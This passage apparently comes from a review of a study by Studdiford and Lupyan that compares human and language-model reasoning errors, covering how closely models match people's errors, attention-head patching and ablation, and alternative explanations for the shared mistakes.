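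In the October 2026 version of the study, 142 people and 46 models answered the main set of questions. People got 71 per cent right. A version of Gemma 4 with 12 billion weights matched them best. It got 61 per cent right, and the difficulty of each type of question for the model had a correlation of 0.89 with its difficulty for people. When a second group of 70 people retried some of the questions they had got wrong, they tended to repeat their mistakes, so carelessness doesn't explain most of the errors. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 scored 90 and 87 per cent but matched people less well, so one system can reason better than another and still be a worse model of human reasoning.

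The researchers then examined the attention heads. For each question, they wrote some variants that changed the answer, for example by replacing "north" with "south", and others that should have left it the same, by replacing a painting with a mountain. They copied each head's activity on a variant into the model's run on the original question and measured how much the output changed. Some heads had more effect when the variant changed the relation, and others when it changed the irrelevant object.

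When Studdiford and Lupyan switched off the heads most sensitive to the objects, the model's answers quickly became less like people's. Switching off the heads most sensitive to the relations reduced the similarity less than switching off heads at random. They found the same pattern when they combined results from 15 models, and again with a new set of questions in which only the object changed. They conclude that the models make human-like errors because they match patterns, even though the models also represent the abstract relations.

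General damage to the network could also explain the result. The heads that respond to objects tend to lie in earlier layers, so switching them off can disturb more of the later computation, and doing so also lowered the model's accuracy more than switching off the other heads did. The random heads came from anywhere else in the network, so they were probably in later layers on average. To rule out general damage, the researchers could switch off random heads from the same layers as the heads that respond to objects.

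The study comes close to meeting the standard that Vankov and colleagues set, because it manipulates the supposed cause instead of relying on a correlation. It does this only for the models, since nobody can switch off the corresponding part of a person. The models could also have learned the human pattern of errors from text that people wrote, without sharing the process that produces it in people. Studdiford and Lupyan controlled for word frequency and for predictability as measured by GPT-2, but these are crude measures of what a large model can learn from text.

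People's errors could also have a different source. Writers seldom mention a stove unless it matters, so a reader may assume that the stew is on it and then reason correctly about the wrong scene. When people were told in the same kind of story that the soup got colder and were asked where it was, they usually chose the table. Researchers could test this explanation by asking both people and models where the stew is before asking whether it gets warmer. If the extra question removed most of the people's errors but few of the models', the two would have been making the same mistake for different reasons.
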